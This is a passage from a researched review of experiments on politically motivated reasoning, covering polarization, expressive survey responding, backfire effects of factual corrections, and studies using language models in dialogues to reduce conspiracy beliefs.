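The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that defences like Jern's don't address the main problem, which in *Rational Polarization* (2023) is that people can often predict their own polarization. A student who moves to a very liberal city may be able to predict that she will be more liberal in a few years. Dorst argues that on the standard Bayesian assumptions this has to be irrational, whatever her background beliefs and whomever she trusts, because someone who can predict which way the evidence will shift her opinion should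 have shifted it already. He rejects those assumptions because evidence is often ambiguous, and more so in one direction than the other. If she finds a flaw in an argument, she knows it is flawed, but if she finds none, she can't tell whether the argument is sound or she missed something. So a person who searches harder for flaws in the other side's arguments could drift towards her own side without misjudging anything she finds. Dorst presents an experiment in support of this effect. His account doesn't settle why she searches harder on one side, and a motive is one possible explanation.

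### The prior-belief objection and Kahan's answer

Kahan's experiments improve on the death penalty study by randomly varying what a piece of evidence implies. But Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that this changes both whether people like the conclusion and whether they expect it. A liberal would like a table to show that a gun ban works, and she usually expects it to. If she accepts such a table more readily, either the wish or the expectation could be the reason.

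Doubting a surprising result can be reasonable, as in Kahan's experiment on the test of open-mindedness. A reader who lets her expectations decide which of two percentages is larger is making an error, but the error may have nothing to do with what she wants to be true.

In a 2016 essay quoted in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Kahan answers that the link between a person's prior belief and her weighing of evidence is "spurious", because both are caused by her motivation to form beliefs that suit her identity. On this view, the liberal's politics led her to expect gun bans to work and now lead her to accept the table. Her expectation would then be another effect of her politics rather than a competing explanation for why she accepts the table.

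Researchers could test these accounts against each other by studying people whose politics and expectations conflict. A Republican who believes that gun bans reduce crime should favour the table in which the ban fails if his identity is driving his answer, but the table in which it succeeds if his prior belief is. Statistical adjustments for prior beliefs also rely on such people, who are uncommon and probably unusual in other ways.

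The adjustment can also leave a gap that is too small or too large. If Kahan is right, it removes part of the effect of identity, which makes the gap too small. If the survey measures prior beliefs crudely, for instance with a single question, some of their effect stays in the gap and makes it too large.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand adjusted for prior beliefs in three experiments, reported in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but the researchers found no evidence that this effect was larger among more cognitively sophisticated people. Sophistication did, fairly consistently, enlarge the effect of prior beliefs. The identity result fits with Stagnaro and colleagues' table-reading experiment, in which adjusting for prior beliefs barely reduced the partisan difference.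 It supports claim A, that values shift factual judgments. The sophistication result changes the meaning of claim B, that skill enlarges the shift, because skilled reasoners who make more use of what they already believe may only be following Bayes' rule.

The philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) calls the wider difficulty observational equivalence, meaning that explanations with or without a motive can fit the same surveys and experiments. A conservative who dismisses a climate scientist may be protecting his standing among his friends, or he may have heard for twenty years, from people he had no reason to doubt, that climate scientists exaggerate. Williams still thinks that partisans reason with a motive, and in *The Case for Partisan Motivated Reasoning* he argues that researchers need a better theory of when group loyalty motivates people to believe things.

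### A message with nothing to learn from

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment that removed the influence of prior beliefs. One question told people that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. The computer then told them either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. This message came from one of two randomly chosen sources: True News, whose messages were always true, or Fake News, whose messages were always false. Participants rated how likely it was that the message came from True News.

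Someone who guesses 50 in good faith thinks the true answer is as likely to lie above 50 as below it. A message of "greater" is therefore just as probable from True News as from Fake News, whatever she believes about crime, and so is a message of "less". Neither should affect her view of the source. Thaler writes the belief of a motivated reasoner as

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive.

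In most experiments, all three terms on the right can differ between Democrats and Republicans. Here the likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero, and the prior odds are the same for both messages. If people trust one message more than the other, only the motive can explain the difference.

About 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk took part, and Thaler analysed the 897 who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. Their ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including immigration, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws, and a replication a year later confirmed the main results. The gap was wider among stronger partisans.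 It did not vary notably with education, so this result does not support claim B.

Nine points is a modest bias, roughly what would result if people treated a welcome message as evidence that its source was truthful, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and an unwelcome one as equally weak evidence against it. But the bias could add up over many messages. In the experiment, people whose guesses already leaned towards their party's view were likely to be wrong in that direction, so the messages they welcomed were often false. As a result, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics.

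The design depends on people reporting their midpoint honestly. A Democrat who expects 45 but hastily types 50 has good reason to believe the message "less". Thaler acknowledges that hasty first guesses that leaned away from people's own party could produce his result. He considers this unlikely and found no sign that people spent longer thinking about welcome messages than unwelcome ones.

Participants might also have rated messages insincerely to support their side. Thaler paid them for accuracy, but the incentive was small. Under his scoring rule, someone who thought the two sources equally likely but answered 60% instead of 50% gave up one point of expected score, worth at most about a cent. His better evidence comes from the half of participants who could revise their original guess after the message. They were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Thaler argues that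 people who only wanted to make a political statement would already have done so in their first guess and had no reason to go further. This seems right for most people, but not for those who use every new question to support their side.

Thaler's experiment is the best evidence so far that some of the partisan difference comes from motive rather than prior belief, but it doesn't identify the motive. A Republican may trust the message that crime rose under Obama because his friends would approve, or because he dislikes Obama and wants to have been right.

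### Separating accuracy from bias

In Germany, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tried to measure how biased each individual is, using an approach from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell signal from noise from other influences on her answers. Their participants judged 20 statements about climate and migration as true or false. For half the statements the correct answer suited the left, as with the false claim that Germany emits much less carbon dioxide per person than China. For the other half it suited the right, as with the true claim that building an electric car takes more energy than building one with a combustion engine. The bias score is

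b′ = z(share correct where the truth suits the right) − z(share correct where the truth suits the left),

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Someone who gets 84% of the first kind right and 50% of the second has a score of 1, a bias to the right. Someone who gets 60% of both right is badly informed but has a score of 0.

In the main study of 1,359 people, the size of a person's bias in either direction was almost uncorrelated with education (0.01) and only weakly correlated with political knowledge (0.15). Neither the science comprehension thesis nor motivated numeracy would predict this. People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration (a correlation of 0.35).

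Stolp and colleagues also compared party with values, which is easier in a country with many parties than in the United States. Values, age and sex together explained 45% of the variation in bias, and adding party raised this only to 47%. This may not mean that people are defending their convictions more than their party, because the questions about values included some on worry about climate change and the growing number of foreigners. Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish such "surface attitudes" on particular issues from the broader worldviews and identities beneath them. It isn't surprising that attitudes to climate and migration predict beliefs about the same issues.

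The score distinguishes bias from ignorance but not motive from prior belief. A Green voter who reads a lot about melting ice and little about car factories will know more of the facts that suit her side, so she will get a left-leaning score even if she has no motive to believe them. Stolp and colleagues kept only statements that left- and right-wing people judged correctly at different rates, which guaranteed some link between politics and the score. They also grant that some participants may have answered strategically.

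### Is one side more biased?

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was the same except for whether it suited their politics. They judged it more favourably when it did, with an average correlation of 0.245. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

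Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that this doesn't show that the two sides are equally biased. The original researchers had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, often to give both sides something to object to, which tends to hide any difference between the sides. Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments don't measure irrational bias. Calling a judgment biased requires a standard of accuracy or consistency, and a person who gives more credit to a study that agrees with her well-founded beliefs may violate neither. They think other research shows that liberals are on average more open to evidence.

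Their second argument repeats the prior-belief objection, and it weakens their own side's case as well as the other's, since it applies to any experiment in which conservatives seem more biased. Ditto and colleagues have themselves called the problem an "empirical catch-22", because people are motivated about the questions they care about, and they already have firm beliefs on those questions. The meta-analysis therefore establishes that the difference in judgment is widespread and about the same size on both sides in experiments of this kind, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from motive.

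### Paying for the truth

All of this assumes that people say what they think. A Republican who says that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton might believe it or, with nothing to lose, might be taking the chance to criticize a Democrat. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some respondents for correct answers. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half.

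Even with this incentive, people who don't know the answer can only guess, and they may as well guess in their party's favour. So in a second experiment the researchers also paid some respondents a smaller amount for saying that they didn't know. If a correct answer pays 30 cents and "don't know" pays 10, anyone less than a third sure of her answer earns more on average by saying she doesn't know. With both payments, the partisan gap shrank by about 80%. Many people who give a partisan answer in a survey seem neither to believe it firmly nor to know that it is false.

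In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked national samples about economic conditions. Supporters of the president's party usually give rosier answers than its opponents. Paying respondents for correct answers reduced the difference, and so did a simple on-screen appeal to be accurate, even though respondents lost nothing by ignoring it. Prior and colleagues suggest that many people treat questions about the economy as questions of opinion unless prompted to do otherwise.

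Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021) that paying people for correct answers also narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. When people could look for information before answering, they still tended to choose sources that suited their side, even though they stood to earn money by being right. Someone who only wanted to cheer for her party would have chosen whichever source was most likely to earn her the money.

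Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two photographs of crowds on the National Mall in Washington, one from his inauguration and one from Obama's in 2009. The crowd in Obama's photograph was plainly much larger. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018) reports the results. When asked which photograph came from which inauguration, 41% of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Clinton voters. Other people were asked only which photograph showed more people, a question that was hard to get sincerely wrong, and 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters.

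Those 15% could see the answer in front of them, so nearly all of the 13-point difference on that question must be expressive responding. The difference on the other question was 33 points. If expressive responding was equally common on both, it would account for about two-fifths of those 33 points, and honest mistakes by people who had never seen the photographs could account for the rest. The expressive share could be higher, though, because misattributing a photograph takes less nerve than denying what is on the screen.

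Khanna and Sood applied the same method to the table-reading task in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (2018), offering some participants a small payment for correctly reporting what the numbers showed. The payment removed part of the usual partisan difference, so some people had evidently read an unwelcome table correctly and given the wrong answer anyway. Participants also showed little bias when asked to recall the numbers themselves. However, those offered payment to report unwelcome results correctly became more biased when they rated how credible the study was, which gave them a reason to disregard the results they had reported.

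Payment removes from less than half to about four-fifths of the partisan gap, depending on the questions and the method of payment. Some of this reduction reflects real changes of belief, because a person with something to gain from being right may think harder and give up a belief she held sincerely a minute earlier. In Kunda's terms, payment strengthens the accuracy goal, so it can reduce motivated reasoning as well as expose partisan cheering.

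A partisan answer that persists when respondents are paid for accuracy may still have a cause other than motivated belief. Some people would rather make their point than take the money, especially when they would give up only a few cents. Thaler cites an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which participants gave up payment to make a political statement. Others give the partisan answer because they have heard it from sources they trust and have no reason to doubt it, so they expect to be paid for it.

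## Experiments that correct the facts

A resident who supports a handgun ban because she thinks it prevents 50 assaults a year might read that it prevents none. She could refuse to believe this, or believe it and still support the ban. Researchers who correct people's facts therefore need to measure both people's factual beliefs and their positions on the issue. For years they focused mostly on the beliefs, because a paper had suggested that corrections can make them less accurate.

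### The backfire effect

In the autumn of 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some read a version with a correction, which described an official report concluding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion and no active programme to make them. The students then rated how much they agreed with a statement that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived.

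In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) report that 32% of conservatives who had not seen the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. The researchers called the conservatives' response a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome claim think of so many reasons for their own view that they end up holding it more firmly. Distrust of the press couldn't easily explain the result, because readers who distrust an article should ignore the correction rather than agree more with the statement.

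There were only 33 conservatives, so if half of them saw the correction, the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to about five people. The wording of the statement may also have mattered. Students who were already sure that Iraq had weapons had some reason to conclude, after reading that nobody could find any, that Saddam had hidden them. That would be a poor reading of the official report, but students could make it without wanting to defend the president.

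The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler tested more corrections on 197 students. When they asked a simpler question about Iraqi weapons, the correction worked on conservatives. A correction of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired, and agreement with it rose from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. A third correction, explaining that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research but had not banned the research, persuaded conservatives and moderates but had no significant effect on liberals, the group expected to hold the mistaken belief. Attributing the articles to Fox News or to the *New York Times* made no detectable difference. Political knowledge also didn't change how strongly ideology affected people's responses, which is some evidence against claim B, although knowing about politics is different from being good at reasoning.

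In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan complains that journalists and others misread his famous paper with Reifler. They took it to show that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive. He and Reifler had claimed neither, and had seen the effect in two of five studies.

### The failure to find it again

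Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) described an early version of their work, in which 8,100 people read corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and simpler wording eliminated the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and they concluded that none of their corrections could trigger backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of the issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%.

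Some of these corrections were easy to accept because they barely contradicted the politician's point. The Republican congressman Paul Ryan had claimed that Barack Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion at taxpayers' expense. The correction said that the number of abortions had fallen steadily during Obama's first term. A conservative can believe that and still think Ryan was right. Wood and Porter knew of the problem and had people rate how closely each correction matched its claim. The scores varied a good deal. A statement that Obama would be a champion of undocumented immigrants, paired with evidence that he had deported a great many of them, scored 82 out of 100, while a pair about American debt to China scored 47.

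Even with that reservation, 52 issues and 10,000 people are much better evidence than a few dozen conservative students, and later reviewers have agreed with Wood and Porter. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, calls backfire effects "fairly rare". It also concludes that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. People who have read a false claim and its correction usually still believe the claim more than people who never encountered it.

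Many false beliefs last for decades, and this can happen even if people accept corrections when they read them. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan gives several reasons. Corrections wear off, and politicians and friendly media go on repeating the claim. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also don't reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

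### Moving in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) draws on a series of randomized experiments to argue that most persuasive information shifts partisans on both sides toward the position it supports, and by roughly the same amount, whether or not they like it. In an earlier dissertation based on 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that the changes were small and that most lasted at least ten days.

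Parallel shifts in opinion help explain how people can be both persuadable and polarized. Suppose Democrats' average support for a policy is 70 on a 100-point scale, Republicans' is 30, and an argument for the policy raises both by 4 points. Both sides have responded to the argument, but they are still 40 points apart.

Parallel updating is hard to reconcile with strong versions of identity-protective cognition, because people who gave unwelcome evidence a likelihood ratio of 1 would not change their beliefs at all. It fits better with a modest bias, like the nine-point difference in Stagnaro and colleagues' table-reading experiment, because two groups can update roughly in parallel even if one updates somewhat less than the other.

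Coppock's experiments left out group cues, such as a statement that the reader's party opposes the argument. In everyday life, political information often comes with such cues, and group loyalty might matter more when it does. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) cites research by Ben Tappin and colleagues that partly answers this objection. In that research, persuasive messages were nearly as effective when people learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

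### Attacking what people care about most

Another objection is that experimenters pick issues that most participants don't care about. People differ in how much abortion matters to them, for example, so giving everyone the same argument about it mixes participants who have a strong view to defend with many who don't. If backfire occurs only among people with strong convictions, averaging across all participants could hide it.

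Velez and Liu tested the backfire hypothesis under conditions meant to favor it. They asked each participant to name a personally important issue, then had GPT-3, an early large language model, write arguments about that issue and questions to measure the person's attitude. They looked for attitude polarization, in which people hold their position more strongly after reading arguments against it.

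In the first two experiments, participants read short arguments for and against their position. Their attitudes did not polarize, and in the second experiment they became a little less certain. In the third, they read a full paragraph against their position, and their attitudes became weaker. Attitudes became stronger only in the last two experiments, when the researchers had the model attack the participant's position harshly.

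Velez and Liu also introduced new measures in the last two experiments, because people who start at the top of a scale have no room to become more extreme. The new measures alone can't account for the polarization, because in the fifth experiment a vitriolic counterargument made attitudes more extreme and a civil one did not. This suggests that people were reacting to hostility more than to being contradicted. The experiment measured attitudes rather than factual beliefs, and people who had just been insulted may have been responding expressively, to show that they were not giving way.

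### How much of a correction reaches the verdict

Claim C, that correcting a fact leaves the moral verdict largely in place, could be true even if corrections never backfire, because people might accept every correction and keep their verdicts. The relevant measure is pass-through, the ratio of the change in attitude to the change in belief.

Suppose researchers tell a random half of their participants that needle exchanges, which give drug users clean needles, have not increased drug use where cities have tried them. The people who don't hear this put the chance that needle exchanges increase drug use at 60% on average, and the people who do put it at 40%. Average support for the exchanges is 45 out of 100 in the first group and 48 in the second. Ignoring the sign, since one figure fell and the other rose,

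pass-through = 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

Pass-through is hard to estimate precisely. If the 3-point difference in support has a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, the pass-through could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.35, even if we know the change in belief exactly. A finding of "no significant effect on attitudes" can therefore mean that the facts made no difference, or that the sample was too small to detect a moderate one.

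Comparing the pass-through with the ratio a survey would find is also useful. Suppose that, among participants who did not hear the correction, people who are 20 points apart on the chance of increased drug use are typically 15 points apart on support. The survey ratio would then be 0.75, five times the pass-through in the experiment. If the belief were producing the support, the two ratios should be similar. A large difference suggests that the support is producing much of the belief, or that something else, such as party, is producing both.

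Many early experiments did not measure the belief after correcting it, so nobody can calculate from them how much opinions changed for a given change in belief. Nyhan and Reifler summarize several. James Kuklinski and colleagues gave Illinois residents a set of facts about welfare, and their opinions on welfare policy did not change. In a second experiment, the same researchers asked students how much of the national budget goes to welfare and how much should, then immediately told them the true figure, and this time opinions changed. Martin Gilens also changed opinions by giving people facts about crime and foreign aid, as did William Howell and Martin West with facts about schools. Where opinions did not change, the participants may not have taken in the facts.

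### Candidates and immigrants

Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood later measured both factual beliefs and feelings about a candidate in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019). Nyhan and Reifler had previously reported the backfire effect, while Porter and Wood had failed to find it. During the 2016 campaign, they showed Americans fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate. The fact-check of his claims about rising crime made beliefs about crime more accurate among supporters of both candidates, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about Trump.

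Changing opinions of a candidate is a demanding test for a factual correction. A voter may have dozens of reasons for preferring Trump, so learning that he was wrong about one statistic should affect her overall opinion only slightly, even if she is reasonable. She may also have already assumed that politicians exaggerate.

In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (2020), Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev and colleagues studied support for a candidate whose campaign depended more on a single issue. During the 2017 French presidential election, they showed some of their 2,480 participants misleading claims about refugees by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, showed others the official figures, and showed others both. Le Pen's claims increased support for her. Adding the official figures corrected people's factual beliefs but did not undo her gain in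 support. Participants who saw only the official figures also learned from them, and were no less likely to support her. The researchers' explanation is that any discussion of refugees, accurate or not, makes voters think about immigration, Le Pen's strongest issue.

If they are right, the usual calculation of pass-through can mislead. A correction might reduce support for Le Pen by making people's beliefs more accurate, and increase it by the same amount by reminding them of the subject. The measured pass-through would then be zero even though the belief affected their support.

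In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) tested whether correcting people's estimates of the immigrant population changes their attitudes to immigration. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country, and a common theory is that people feel threatened by minorities they think are large. In seven survey experiments over eleven years, the researchers gave people the true figure. People's estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the reverse.

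Seven experiments had the same result, so a small sample is unlikely to explain it. But perhaps few people's attitudes depend on the number of immigrants. Someone who worries about crime or wages, or who welcomes immigrants on principle, has little reason to change her mind on learning that they make up 13% of the population instead of 25%.

Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal (2020) found larger changes in attitudes when they corrected other facts as well. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, they gave half of their American participants five statistics about immigrants, covering their numbers, their rates of unemployment and imprisonment, and their ability to speak English. Attitudes to legal immigrants improved, mostly among Republicans and others who had started with more negative views, and in the second of the two experiments the improvement was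 still there a month later. The researchers also analysed a large experiment in several countries, in which people told the share of immigrants in their country became less likely to say there were too many. The number alone can therefore change some answers, despite what Hopkins and colleagues found.

This is good evidence against a strong form of claim C, in which facts never affect moral and political attitudes. It also goes against the expectation that people with the most hostile attitudes will be the hardest to move. We can't tell which of the five statistics produced the effect. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, since all the facts favoured immigrants, though that is less likely to explain their answers a month later.

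### Recent experiments on climate and vaccines

Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, first asked people to predict how climate sceptics would respond to news articles about climate change. People who favoured climate action expected the articles to have no effect on sceptics, but sceptics expected other sceptics to become considerably more sceptical. Belief in the backfire effect therefore seems to be common even among the people who are supposed to show it.

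The researchers then randomly assigned 1,000 American sceptics to read one of 60 such articles or an article on an unrelated subject. Those who read about the climate became more concerned by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for a single short article. But on average they did not become more supportive of climate policies, more willing to change their own behaviour or more generous to environmental groups when they could give away part of their payment.

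Tohidi and colleagues offer two explanations. The articles were mostly about how serious climate change is and said little about what to do, so readers may have become worried without learning of a policy worth supporting. Alternatively, sceptics may doubt the science to justify not wanting action, in which case removing the doubt wouldn't change their preference. Milder sceptics did become more supportive of climate policy, which is some evidence that the second explanation doesn't apply to everyone, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

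For *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, Churchill, Gao and Rong (2026) paid 288 Democrats and 291 Republicans in August 2024 to guess how Democrats or Republicans had answered questions about COVID-19 in an earlier survey. Each participant then learned one true figure. Participants from both parties had overestimated infections by about 20 percentage points, but the only figure that clearly affected whether people intended to get vaccinated was the other party's vaccination rate. People who learned that they had underestimated it became more likely to say they would get the vaccine.

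If people chose their position to set themselves apart from the other party, this figure should have had the opposite effect. But the experiment covered five facts about each of two parties, so only about 58 people learned each figure. Checks by Churchill and colleagues suggest that the result is not due to chance, but it still needs repeating. The intention to get vaccinated also depends heavily on personal risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about moral verdicts.

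### Why the verdict might stay put

A low pass-through has at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for claim C.

A person's moral verdict may never have depended on the factual belief. Death penalty supporters surveyed by Ellsworth and Ross said their support did not depend on deterrence. They may have added the belief that it deters crime afterwards as a justification, in which case correcting that belief would leave their actual reasons for the verdict untouched.

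People may instead have based their verdict on the fact until it was corrected, then found another reason for it. A supporter of the Iraq war who accepts that there were no weapons can still say that Saddam was a tyrant. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted a fact and then changed who they blamed for it, or accepted it while doubting the source. Nyhan and Reifler found a hint of this in their second experiment on Iraqi weapons. Among conservatives who did not see the correction, believing in the weapons was fairly closely related to thinking that Bush was right to invade (a correlation of 0.54), but among those who saw it, the correlation was only 0.10. Those who saw it seem to have given up the belief and separated their view of the war from it, though the study had only about 60 conservatives, so these correlations are very imprecise.

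Finally, the verdict may have shifted without the researchers detecting it. Suppose a supporter of the handgun ban gives each prevented assault a weight of 1 and the lost liberty a weight of 20. A correction that lowers her estimate from 50 prevented assaults to 30 reduces the ban's net value to her from 30 to 10, but she still votes for it. An experimenter who records only her vote would conclude that the fact made no difference.

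To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people beforehand which belief matters most to their verdict. They could then randomly correct that belief, correct a different one, or give information about something irrelevant, and measure the verdict on a fine scale along with the person's other reasons and how much weight she gives them. Another group could read a purely moral argument of the kind Liu and Ditto used, to check that the scale can register a change at all. The explanations make different predictions:

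| Explanation | After correcting the belief she called most important | Her other reasons afterwards | After a purely moral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict never rested on the fact | verdict stays | about as important as before | verdict can move |
| Another reason took over | verdict stays | more important than before | verdict can move |
| The measure is too weak | verdict seems to stay | may seem unchanged | verdict seems to stay |

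If correcting the belief most important to a verdict clearly changes the verdict, and correcting another belief hardly changes it, then some of the earlier experiments in which people's beliefs changed but their verdicts barely did were correcting the wrong facts.

Patrick Liu, Velez's collaborator on the tailored arguments, describes a forthcoming paper with part of this design. Participants discussed a deeply held position with a language model and described the belief most central to it. They then read a counterargument to that belief, a counterargument to a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or unrelated text. Both counterarguments weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effects were still there ten days later. The counterargument to the central belief changed attitudes more and for longer.

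This result is hard to explain if people's stated reasons are only justifications added afterwards, because removing such a reason should not change the attitude. It suggests that pass-through is low partly because researchers usually choose which fact to correct, and many participants don't much care about that fact. But a belief that someone calls central may be partly moral, such as the belief that a fetus is a person, and an argument against it is not a correction of fact. The participants also came from online convenience samples. The experiment therefore weakens claim C for the factual beliefs that people rely on, but it doesn't show how many of their verdicts rely on factual beliefs.

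### Making corrections easier to accept

One way researchers have tried to make people less resistant to evidence is by telling them that experts agree. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This improved their estimates of the scientific consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but increased their own belief in climate change and its human causes by only 0.06 to 0.10. It did not directly increase support for public action. A second message, which added that scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

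By the same calculation as before, people's own beliefs changed about 0.13 to 0.21 times as much as their estimates of what scientists think. Much of the correction's effect was therefore lost before any question of policy arose. We would expect this from Kahan's distinction between knowing what scientists believe and believing it oneself. However, his theory also suggests that the message should work worst on the right, and it worked better on right-leaning people and on those who trusted climate scientists less. These groups had underestimated the consensus by more, so they had more to learn.

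Self-affirmation addresses the motive more directly. Before reading unwelcome evidence, people write about something else they value, such as their family or a skill. Feeling secure about themselves should reduce their need to defend their political beliefs. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele (2000) reported in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* that people who had done this were more persuaded by evidence against their views on capital punishment. If the effect were reliable, it would be strong evidence for motivated reasoning, because writing about one's family changes neither the evidence nor one's prior belief.

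Self-affirmation does not seem to work reliably, at least in politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues, combined studies by several research teams that had used different versions of the exercise and measured political attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracies and hostility between the parties. The exercise had little effect on any of them. This could mean that people don't defend political beliefs to protect their self-worth, or that a few minutes of writing are too weak to matter. Identity-protective cognition never clearly implied that the exercise would help, since the refinery worker's colleagues will be just as suspicious of him after he has written about his children.

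Presenting evidence with a remedy that people like has had more success, as in Campbell and Kay's experiment with free-market solutions. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) found something similar in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants evaluated a study on climate change after reading about either limits on carbon emissions or geoengineering, which means using technology to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. People with opposing worldviews disagreed less about the study's validity if they had read about geoengineering. The experiment concerned how people judge evidence, so it doesn't show whether those who accepted the study then wanted different policies.

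Corrections can also come from a messenger the audience trusts. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend using trusted sources to correct health misinformation, including religious, political and community leaders. Churchill and colleagues cite several studies in which Republicans were more inclined to trust messages about vaccines from prominent Republicans such as Trump. Such a messenger might work because the claim becomes safe to accept within the group, or because people reasonably give more weight to someone they think is honest. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a messenger whom the group likes but does not consider a reliable source on the subject.

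## Experiments with AI conversations

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply facts on almost any subject and respond to the reasons a particular person gives for a belief, whereas a fact-check gives everyone the same correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a large language model to argue people out of conspiracy theories, and many later experiments build on theirs.

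Each participant described a conspiracy theory she found convincing and gave her evidence for it. A model restated her belief in a sentence, and she rated her confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. She then exchanged several messages with a model instructed to change her mind, and rated the sentence again. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recall in *Just the Facts* that belief fell by about 0.8 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and that the effect was still there two months later. These effects are very large for a correction, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that conspiracy theorists ignore evidence.

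### Finding the active ingredient

People may have changed their minds for reasons other than the facts. The researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, so some may have deferred to it. Others may have felt less defensive in a private, friendly chat than when talking with a person. Costello and colleagues tested these explanations on 1,290 Americans by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

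| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told the model to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the model to be brief, which halved the number of words | 13.8 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

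Only the instruction to avoid evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. In the other versions, the model made about 13 specific factual claims per conversation, for example that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. When told to avoid evidence and reasoning, it used analogies and stories, and usually asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11.

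In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after one on an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

Other features may still help a little, because the researchers could reliably detect a change in the first experiment only if it cut the effect by more than half. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, precise details and logical argument, so the results don't show which of these convinced people.

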